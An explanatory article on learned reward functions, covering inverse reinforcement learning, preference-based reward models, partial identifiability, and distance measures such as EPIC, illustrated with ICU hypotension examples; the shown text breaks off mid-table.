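# Validating Learned Reward Functions and Using Them to Score Other Systems and Flag Inappropriate Actions

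## What a learned reward function is and how it is used to train, score and flag

A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or an outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent uses trial and error to look for the behaviour that collects the most reward. A game's score can serve as the reward function, but medicine, driving and conversation have no built-in score, and people who try to write a reward function for them by hand tend to leave things out.

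A learned reward function fills that gap. An algorithm estimates it from two main kinds of data. One is an agent's behaviour, which is used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. The other is judgements from people, or from AI systems standing in for them, about which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. Researchers who work on language models usually call a reward function learned from these judgements a reward model.

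A learned reward function is an estimate of the true reward, which the experimenter knows in a simulation but usually nobody knows elsewhere. It can be used to train a new agent, score other agents, or flag individual bad actions. How closely it must match the true reward depends on the use.

### Low blood pressure as a decision problem

Doctors in intensive care treat low blood pressure (hypotension) mainly with fluids and drugs that narrow the blood vessels (vasopressors). They make repeated treatment decisions as the patient's condition changes, and each decision affects the next. The standard mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process.

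The first ingredient of a Markov decision process is the state, a description of the situation at one moment. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez described each of 16,502 patients every 30 minutes by measurements such as mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and lactate. The second ingredient is the action. They sorted vasopressor and fluid doses into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions per step. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used a coarser version in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, with 200 states and four actions. The third ingredient is the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that a patient in state s who gets treatment a is in state s′ one step later. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. That is a simplification for a hospital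 patient, since doctors also act on things that no database records.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness. A run of behaviour under a policy yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) sets it at 0.98, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 82% of its weight.

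An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a patient's pressure is low now, an hour in the target range has a reward of 1, an hour of low pressure has a reward of 0, and only this hour and the next two count. The probability that low pressure reaches the range by the next hour is 0.9 with a vasopressor and 0.5 with waiting. Once in the range, it stays there. A policy of always treating low pressure then has an expected return of 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.99, or about 1.83. A policy of always waiting has an expected return of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.75, or about 1.21. Treating is the best policy here, so the regret of waiting is the difference between the two expected returns under the true reward, about 0.62.

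Regret belongs to a whole policy. Advantage belongs to one action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return that a policy expects from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it expects if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. A doctor who normally waits, but gives the drug this once, expects 1.79 instead of 1.21. The advantage of the drug is therefore 0.58. It falls a little short of 0.62 because this doctor goes back to waiting if the first dose fails.

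All of this requires a reward, which can be written by hand. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, gives full reward between 65 and 80, and subtracts penalties for vasopressor use and raised lactate. Such penalties are easy to forget. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that an intensivist asked about the goal might mention raising the pressure but omit the equally real wish to keep the vasopressor dose low. The intensivist's actions do reflect that wish, which is the argument for learning the reward from behaviour.

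### Learning a reward from behaviour

Most IRL methods describe a run of behaviour by features such as hours in the target range and total drug dose. They define the reward as a weighted sum of these features and try to find the weights. Data alone cannot determine the weights, because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same expert's behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among these functions.

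Maximum-entropy IRL chooses through probability. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent follows a path ζ with probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Of all the distributions that reproduce the agent's average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it commits to nothing beyond what the data require.

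To fit the weights, the algorithm computes the feature totals that its current reward would produce, compares them with the demonstrated totals, and moves each weight in the direction of the difference. If real patients spend 70% of their hours in the target range and the model's patients spend only 50%, the algorithm raises the weight on that feature. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

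The formula above suits settings where actions have certain outcomes, which is not the case in medicine. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in a random environment, the plain version introduces a bias towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky results. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It gives each action in a state a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q now includes a bonus for randomising. Differences in value can then be calculated from how often each action is chosen. If doctors in some state choose vasopressors 80% of the time and fluids 20%, the difference in value under the model is ln(80/20), about 1.4.

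The method treats more likely actions as better. This lets it treat an occasional bad decision as a random slip, which is useful with human data. It also means that a mistake most doctors make gets a high score.

Max-margin IRL does not use probabilities. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step, it finds the feature weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops when the margin has shrunk to some small ε. Some mixture of the policies on the list then performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights of bounded size.

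The two approaches differ when the expert is imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues object that margin planning, a later relative of Abbeel and Ng's method, has trouble when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. It also cannot estimate how improbable a given behaviour is. They compared the methods on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, against 75.3% for margin planning. But a model that predicted the fastest route, with no learned preferences, got 72.4%. Most of the match came from the road network, so predicting routes well is weak evidence that the learned preferences are right.

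### Learning a reward from judgements

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate a task well, but people can still recognise a good result. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this idea, in which a reward is first learned from a user's feedback and a policy is then trained on it. They explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

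The usual feedback is a choice between two items, and the usual model of that choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid(R(x) − R(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y)))).

If x has reward 2 and y has reward 1, a difference of 1, the model predicts that a judge prefers x about 73% of the time. It predicts 95% when the difference is 3 and 50% when the rewards are equal. Rewards of 7 and 6 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula.

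Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to rewards. The algorithm adjusts R to make many observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −ln P for each choice. If the reward for x is 1 higher than the reward for y, the penalty is 0.31 when a judge picks x and 1.31 when a judge picks y, so a surprising choice changes the rewards more.

Skalse and colleagues use the same formula to compare whole runs of behaviour, with returns in place of single rewards and a factor β that sets how reliable the judge is. They call the judge's errors Boltzmann noise, meaning that judges make mistakes more often when the two options are close in value. This is an assumption about how people judge, and it covers only random error. If every judge is biased towards long answers, R will reward length as though it were quality.

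Language models fit the scheme with little adjustment. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the current text as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition appends the token to the text, so it is deterministic and known in advance. The reward is the only missing part and has to be learned from data.

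They also allow combinations of tokens as actions. For reward models, it is convenient to treat the prompt as the state and the entire answer as a single action. Each run then lasts one step, so the return equals the reward, discounting has no effect, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the model's answers to that prompt. Treating a patient can't be simplified this way, because today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow.

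### Training, scoring and flagging

Under a criterion from Skalse and colleagues, a learned reward is good enough for a given computation if it yields the same result as the true reward, however much the two differ otherwise. Training, scoring and flagging compute different things from the reward, so the standard differs for each.

A learned reward function is adequate for training a new policy if the policy it ranks highest is also ranked highest by the true reward, even if it scores every mediocre or terrible policy wrongly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point for IRL. In practice, training algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues think it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return.

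Scoring needs that ordering from the start, at least over the systems under comparison. If a hospital wants to rank three treatment programs, the learned reward must put those three in the right order, even if all of them are far from the best possible. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function transfers to another agent more readily than a policy does, because it describes the goal but not how to reach it. This makes scoring attractive, but it does not show that the ranking will be correct.

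Flagging a treatment as inappropriate requires a finer comparison, because the reward function must correctly compare that treatment with the others available to the same patient in the same state. V(s) is the same for all of them, so comparing their advantages is equivalent to comparing Q(s, a), and the evaluator must choose whose behaviour Q assumes after the treatment. Ranking the treatments is enough to show that a better one existed, but flagging only losses above a threshold also requires the size of the gap.

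A reward can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose that each patient needs just one decision, and that the values in some state are as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Treatment | Value under the true reward | Value under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 10 | 10 |
| Vasopressor | 9 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 8 |

A policy trained on the learned reward correctly gives fluids. But the same reward ranks a hospital that does nothing above one that gives vasopressors, and it would flag giving vasopressors, the nearly harmless choice, as the grave one.

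A learned reward function can order actions correctly in every state and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose 90% of patients have a common condition, in which the wrong treatment causes a true loss of 1, and 10% have a rare condition, in which it causes a loss of 20. Hospital P errs only on the common cases, and on all of them, while Hospital Q errs only on the rare cases, and on all of them. Their average losses are 0.9 and 2.0, so P is better. If the learned reward function prefers the right treatment in both conditions but sets the loss from the rare error at 5, the average losses become 0.9 and 0.5, and Q ranks first. A learned reward function can also rank systems correctly while flagging the wrong actions. Suppose it instead prefers the wrong treatment in the rare condition, again by 5. A hospital that always treats correctly still outscores one that always errs, by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4,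 but every flag in the rare condition falls on a patient who got the right treatment.

Abbeel and Ng prove that their policy performs close to the expert's, but they say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. The 2021 hypotension study computed policies from three hand-made rewards, one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the probability of death, and one on whether the patient left intensive care alive. The resulting policies were largely similar. The study presents this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for choosing treatments, but it also means that a sensible policy is poor evidence for the particular reward behind it.

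Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez come closest to checking the reward itself. They showed theirs to a practising intensivist, who agreed that it should be very low for low blood pressure with poor urine output and high for good blood pressure with good urine output. The intermediate rewards were less convincing. At times the reward penalised creatinine, a marker of kidney function, more than blood pressure, although vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine. When they reran the algorithm, the extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of the small and intermediate ones changed. A reward like this may well separate a patient in shock from a stable one, but whether it flags a choice between two treatments that both lead to middling states could depend on which run produced it.

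## What behaviour and feedback leave undetermined about a reward

More patients might not have settled the order of those intermediate rewards. Two reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. The all-zero reward is the extreme case, because it makes every policy optimal, including whatever the expert does. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability. The data narrow the reward down to a set, and choosing within that set requires something other than the data.

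Skalse and colleagues write f for the function that turns a reward into data, such as an expert's policy or a judge's choices. With unlimited data, a learning algorithm finds some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R), where R is the true reward, but R′ need not be R. By their criterion, this ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ gives the user the same result as R. The same data can therefore be enough to train a policy but too ambiguous to score one.

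### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of returns unchanged. The size of a loss has no meaning until someone fixes the scale, so a rule such as "flag any action that loses more than 5" depends on a choice that the ranking does not determine.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

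R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential of a state comes in when the agent arrives and goes out again when the agent leaves. Over a run of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, all the potentials in between cancel:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run goes on forever, γⁿ approaches 0. If it ends, Skalse and colleagues require the final state to have potential 0. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can affect the starting state.

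Suppose an agent at A can go to B for a reward of 1 or to C for a reward of 0. From either state, one more step with reward 0 ends the run. The discount factor γ is 1, Φ(B) = −3, and every other potential is 0.

| Run | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, then stop | 1, then 0 | 1 | −2, then +3 | 1 |
| A to C, then stop | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

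The returns are still 1 and 0, but the better first step now has an immediate reward of −2, against 0 for the worse one. Flagging actions by immediate reward would therefore flag the better step. Using advantages avoids this mistake, because shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), which leaves their difference unchanged. In the example, Q for going to B is −2 + 3 = 1, as before. Incomplete recordings can also mislead. If the recording stops at B, the run appears to have earned −2, and a ranking based on such recordings is reversed.

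In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, because a potential of k in every state changes each step's reward by −(1 − γ)k. In tasks that can end, adding a constant can change which policy is optimal, since a bonus for every step favours long runs.

The remaining change, S′-redistribution, moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected value for each state and action. For example, the vasopressor brings low blood pressure into the target range 90% of the time. One reward function might give 1 for success and 0 for failure, and another 0 for success and 9 for failure. Both average 0.9. For waiting, which works half the time, the second function can give 0 for success and 1 for failure, which matches the first function's average of 0.5. The second function seems to reward keeping patients ill, yet it gives every policy the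 same expected return as the first, as long as the success rates stay at 0.9 and 0.5. The two functions therefore agree on averages over many patients but score individual patients' records differently. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never happen. In a language model, each token leads to exactly one next text, so S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for those transitions.

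### The same best policies or the same ordering

Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

"All policies" includes those that randomise, so the condition requires more than putting individual treatments in the right order. Suppose that in some state the true values of fluids, a vasopressor and no treatment are 10, 9 and 1, and a learned reward gives them 10, 2 and 1. The order is correct, but the learned reward can still misrank hospitals. A hospital that always gives the vasopressor has a true value of 9, compared with 5.5 for one that gives fluids to half its patients and nothing to the rest. The learned reward scores them 2 and 5.5. Real systems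 do mix their choices, so a reward used to rank them must get the relative sizes of the gaps between treatments right, as well as the order.

Far more rewards agree only on which policies are best. You can construct one by choosing any value for each state, setting the rewards of the best actions to produce those values, and giving every other action any reward that leaves it worse, by any amount. The best policies stay the same, but the ranking of the others can change. Such a reward is enough for training a new policy, at least if the training finds the optimum. But scoring other systems mostly means comparing policies that fall short of the best in different ways, and a reward that is right only about the best policies gives no information about which shortfall is worse.

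### What each kind of data leaves open

Demonstrations from an expert who always acts optimally are a poor basis for scoring, because they can show only which policies are best. Skalse and Abate prove that in every task, except one with a single state and two actions, some rewards agree on the best policies but rank the others differently. Some demonstrations still determine the full ranking, as when an expert choosing once among three actions uses two of them, so that only the third can be worse. Even the best policies are certain only if the expert displays every optimal action. If the expert habitually picks one of two equally good actions, the other looks inferior.

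An optimal expert also avoids bad states, so runs sampled from its policy do not show them. Skalse and colleagues find that rewards in states the expert never visits can vary greatly, provided that they do not give it a reason to go there. A weaker system is likely to spend time in those states.

Noisy experts reveal more about the reward, because under the maximum-entropy model the gaps in value between actions can be inferred from how often the expert takes each one. A doctor who always chose the same treatment would reveal no gap. The same holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q* assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, and β sets how consistent the agent is. Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of behaviour determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes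 the policy ordering. Such demonstrations are therefore enough for scoring in the same environment.

That result assumes unlimited data and a correct model. With finite data, the estimates are worst for rare actions, which are often the bad ones that an evaluator most wants to measure. Luck may determine whether doctors made some choice twice or four times in 10,000 cases, but the difference changes the estimated gap by ln 2, about 0.7.

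Comparisons can reveal even more, depending on what the judge compares. If the judge sees only whole runs, the original and the shaped reward in the A-B-C example both predict that the run through B wins 73% of the time, so the choices cannot distinguish them. If the judge also compares single steps, the original reward predicts 73% for the step to B and the shaped one 12%, so the data soon rule one out. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward completely, except on transitions that cannot happen. These comparisons include a single step against no step at all, which few human judges could assess sensibly. Comparisons of whole runs cannot detect shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state.

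Even that restriction on the potentials requires comparisons between runs that start in different states. In language-model data, the two answers being compared usually share a prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt does not change the predicted choices. These constants cancel when two models are compared on the same prompts, but they can determine which model scores higher when the prompts differ.

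The judge's errors are useful here, as the doctors' were. If the judge picks x over y 73% of the time, we can infer that x's reward is higher by 1, whereas if the judge never errs, we learn only that x is better. Knowing only the order of the outcomes may not be enough to choose between treatments when their results are uncertain. Suppose one treatment always leads to an outcome worth 5, and another leads to an outcome worth 10 or 1 with equal chances. The second treatment is better, since it is worth 5.5 on average. A learned reward that values the outcomes worth 10, 5 and 1 at 6, 5 and 1 agrees with every error-free choice between them, but it values the second treatment at 3.5 and so ranks the treatments in the wrong order. The extra information from errors depends heavily on the assumed formula, though. If the judge errs in some other pattern, the algorithm infers the wrong differences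 from how often the judge picks each option.

| Data, unlimited and correctly modelled | What stays open | Enough for the best policies? | Enough for the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, with all ties shown | Any change that keeps the best actions best | Yes | Almost never |
| Maximum-entropy or Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starts, unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
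| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale, and in some tasks all gap sizes | Not in every task | Not in every task |

Combining two sources of data helps when each one resolves an ambiguity about the reward that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general but add that, within one environment, most kinds of data seem to leave much the same ambiguities. They expect observing the same agent in several environments to help more.

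### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Every entry in that table assumes that the demonstrator or judge behaves as the algorithm models them, but people do not. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, gives simple examples of how inference can go wrong. A risk-averse person takes a safe option with a lower expected value, and the algorithm infers that the safe option was worth more. Someone who does not know about a shortcut takes the long road, and the algorithm places a reward along that road. In another example, an agent fetches a key before opening a chest, but the data do not record who holds the key. Maximum-entropy IRL then assigns a reward to the path itself. Similarly, if hospital records omitted a patient's allergy, a drug avoided because of it would look worthless.

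In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is worth trusting depends on how much an error in the model of human behaviour distorts the learned reward. No such model will be exactly right. Skalse writes that "we should probably give up on IRL" if a slight error in the model can ruin the reward, but a roughly plausible model is good enough if the error in the reward grows in proportion to the error in the model.

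Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still finds the best policies if, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, however the mistakes are distributed. This is a lenient condition for training. Scoring needs the correct ordering of policies, and for that the algorithm tolerates only a wrong value of β, because changing β only rescales the reward. For the same purpose, the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of its own noise setting.

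The assumed value of β may be wrong, but β has to be the same in every state, and uneven skill breaks that condition. Suppose doctors are more consistent with a common condition, where β = 2, than with a rare one, where β = 1. A wrong choice truly loses 1 unit of reward in the common condition and 2 in the rare one. In both, βQ differs by 2 between the right and wrong choices, so the doctors choose correctly with odds of about 7.4 to 1. An algorithm that assumes a single β therefore infers equal losses. It still finds the best treatment for everyone, but when it scores hospitals, it gives mistakes on rare cases half the weight they should have relative to mistakes on common ones.

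Errors about discounting can do more damage. In the example of A, B and C, suppose the algorithm assumes γ = 0.99 but the demonstrator does not discount at all. Shaping with γ = 0.99 and Φ(B) = 300 gives the step to B a reward of 1 + 297 = 298 and the step after it −300. At a discount of 0.99, the path through B is worth 298 − 297 = 1, so the algorithm finds that this reward fits the demonstrator's choices as well as the simple one does. Without discounting, the path is worth −2, and C becomes the better choice. If the error in the discount is smaller, a larger potential has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that no algorithm of the usual kinds can guarantee an error below half the maximum of their distance measure if its discount is wrong, however slightly. The same holds if its model of how the environment responds to actions is wrong. Psychologists have also found that people discount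 hyperbolically, a pattern that no single γ reproduces.

These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours small rewards is unlikely to choose 298 and −300 to explain a difference of 1, and the theorem does not give the probability of such a choice. In a related worst-case result, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, but their proof uses rewards close to zero. If one action is better by only 0.01, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the agent picks it 50.25% of the time. A thousand observations are too few to identify the better action, because the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an agent is unlikely to be so nearly indifferent to everything, but near-indifference in some states is common, and in those states even the sign of a learned difference is unreliable.

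Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) are more encouraging than the worst cases. Wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Learning from demonstrators of limited skill

Max-margin methods work poorly when the expert is imperfect, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the chosen features always leave out something the expert cared about. Other methods are designed to require less of the demonstrator.

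*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the model of noise with a limit on how bad each demonstrator may be. The method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's observed behaviour stays within the declared limit. Suppose one doctor always gives fluids, another always gives a vasopressor, and each is at most 1 short of the best treatment. Under every reward the method keeps, fluids and the vasopressor then differ by at most 1, and no third treatment beats either by more than 1. An evaluator can rank two hospitals under all of these rewards to see whether the ranking depends on which one is chosen. But someone has to declare the limits, and if they are only upper limits, the all-zero reward satisfies them all, as does any reward scaled down far enough.

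The robot can also ask for better demonstrations. People who guide a robot may attend to some features of a task and neglect others, and a standard algorithm infers that they don't care about the neglected ones. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β and has the robot request further demonstrations that attend to the features the first ones covered poorly. For these new demonstrations, the algorithm sets β high for the requested features and low for the rest, and it assumes that the underlying reward hasn't changed. Suppose a person first carries a cup close to a laptop, then keeps it well clear when asked to mind the laptop. The algorithm gives more weight to the second demonstration when it infers how much distance from the laptop matters, which it can do only because the robot asked about that feature.

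### Can behaviour alone separate goals from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a demonstrator's goals and faults cannot both be learned from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. Behaviour reveals only the policy π = p(R). For any R, at least one planner produces π, namely the one that ignores its reward and always outputs π.

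Suppose doctors withhold vasopressors from a certain group of patients. They may be right that the drug does these patients more harm than good, or they may share an exaggerated fear of it. A reward function inferred on the first assumption would flag doctors who give the drug, while one inferred on the second would flag doctors who withhold it. Watching the same people in more environments can narrow the ambiguity from S′-redistribution, but it may not show whether the doctors are right or biased, because a planner can contain a different bias for each environment.

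Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows π anyway. In the second, the person greedily collects a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes. In the third, the person gets a reward of −1 for following π and always seeks the lowest reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward also works on the correct explanation. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so does a person who has the opposite reward, −R, and pursues it exactly backwards, and the program for this is longer by little more than two minus signs. Scoring hospitals with −R instead of R would reverse their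 ranking.

Scoring a different hospital requires the reward without the planner, so the choice of split between them matters. For prediction, any split that yields the right events will do. One objection to the argument is therefore fair only for prediction. It holds that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and they could also choose an absurd split, with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event.

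Another reply challenges a weaker step. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This detail makes the explanation complex, but it does not show that a shorter program could generate the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the real goals and biases might be the most compact way to produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments.

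Neither reply rules out the reversed explanation. Even if the correct pair is the shortest of all, its reversal is only slightly longer. A preference for short programs would then favour the correct pair by a fixed factor, and more data could not increase that factor because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

In practice, an assumption from outside the data rules out the reversal. People who study intensive care assume that doctors aren't trying, and failing, to make their patients die. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They observe that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share many of these assumptions. The hope is that building a few of them into the algorithm would let data settle the rest. Excluding absurd cases requires very little outside knowledge, but deciding whether the doctors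 in the earlier example were prudent or too fearful requires knowing what vasopressors do to those patients, which can't be learned just by watching the doctors.

Judgements have the same problem, because a judge's choices are behaviour too. If judges regularly miss a certain kind of factual error, they make the same choices as judges who notice the error and don't mind it. More comparisons from the same judges only increase the algorithm's confidence that the error is harmless.

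## Measuring how far a learned reward lies from a known one

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. The two will almost certainly differ, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that with almost any difference, some policy beats another under one reward and loses to it under the other. The only exceptions are when both rewards order all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. An evaluator therefore has to measure the size of the difference, preferably on a scale that bounds how much return can be lost by choosing the wrong policy.

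### Comparing numbers, weights and behaviour

The obvious measure of the distance between two rewards, the sum of their squared differences over every transition, fails for two reasons that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders. Arora and Doshi add that two rewards can agree on nearly all state-action pairs and still lead to very different behaviour because of the few on which they differ.

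Researchers in human-robot interaction often compare feature weights instead. They usually measure alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weight vectors, which doesn't depend on the vectors' scale. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, tested this measure on a simulated robot that drives along curved paths to a goal. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, and two estimates of the user's weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

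| Weights for length and smoothness | Alignment | True reward, first goal | True reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (true) | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same alignment. They differ in how much true reward the robot collects, but the estimate that yields more for the first goal yields less for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss in true reward can be arbitrarily large if alignment is even slightly below 1, and that an estimate that yields nearly all the available reward in one task may yield almost none in another.

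They also checked how often this matters, using a car-like robot that passes people, a driving simulator and an arm that serves drinks. Alignment correlated only moderately with the share of the attainable reward that the robot collected, at 0.41 to 0.45 on average, and for some users the correlation was negative. The share collected in one version of a task predicted the share in another version weakly for the two driving tasks (0.44 and 0.48) and well for the arm (0.80). The estimates in this experiment were random weight vectors, not learned rewards, and many were probably worse than a learned reward would be, so the correlations among good estimates could be different.

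Inverse learning error (ILE), which Arora and Doshi recommend, also measures behaviour. It compares the value of each state under the expert's policy with its value under the policy computed from the learned reward:

ILE = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖,

where both values use the true reward. Counting the states in which the two policies choose different actions would be simpler, but a single wrong action can ruin a task, and two different actions can be equally good. ILE handles both cases correctly.

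The ILE's weakness is that it evaluates only the best policy under the learned reward. In the earlier example, fluids, a vasopressor and no treatment are truly worth 10, 9 and 1, and a learned reward values them at 10, 2 and 8. The ILE is zero because both rewards rank fluids first. But the learned reward ranks no treatment above the vasopressor, so a policy trained on it would stop treating patients if fluids ran out.

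Comparing returns takes other policies into account. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use episode return correlation as a baseline. They compute the return of many recorded runs under both rewards and correlate the two lists. This works if all runs start and end in the same states, because shaping then adds the same constant to every return, but it fails when the starting states vary. Suppose two runs from start X have returns of 0 and 1, and so do two runs from start Y. A shaped copy of the reward with a potential of −10 at X changes the first two returns to 10 and 11 and leaves the other two unchanged. The shaped reward ranks all policies as the original does, but the correlation between the two lists falls from 1 to 0.10.

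### Removing shaping before comparing

Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and then compares rewards one transition at a time. To use it, the evaluator first chooses a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a coverage distribution D over the transitions on which to compare the rewards. In practice, D usually comes from recorded runs, and the other two distributions are the frequencies of states and actions in those runs.

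The next step converts each reward to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If m(s) is the average reward for going from s to a random next state by a random action, the formula adds γm(s′), subtracts m(s) and subtracts a constant. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), and so lowers m(s) by Φ(s) too. Subtracting m(s) therefore adds Φ(s) back. Adding γm(s′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way.

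The evaluator then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions from D, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.32, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum of 1. The square root stretches the scale near perfect agreement, so even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

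A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is either low or in range, there is only one action, all four transitions are equally common, and γ is 0.5. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in range. A shaped copy of this reward uses a potential of 4 for "in range" and 0 for "low".

| Transition | Original | Shaped | Original, canonical | Shaped, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
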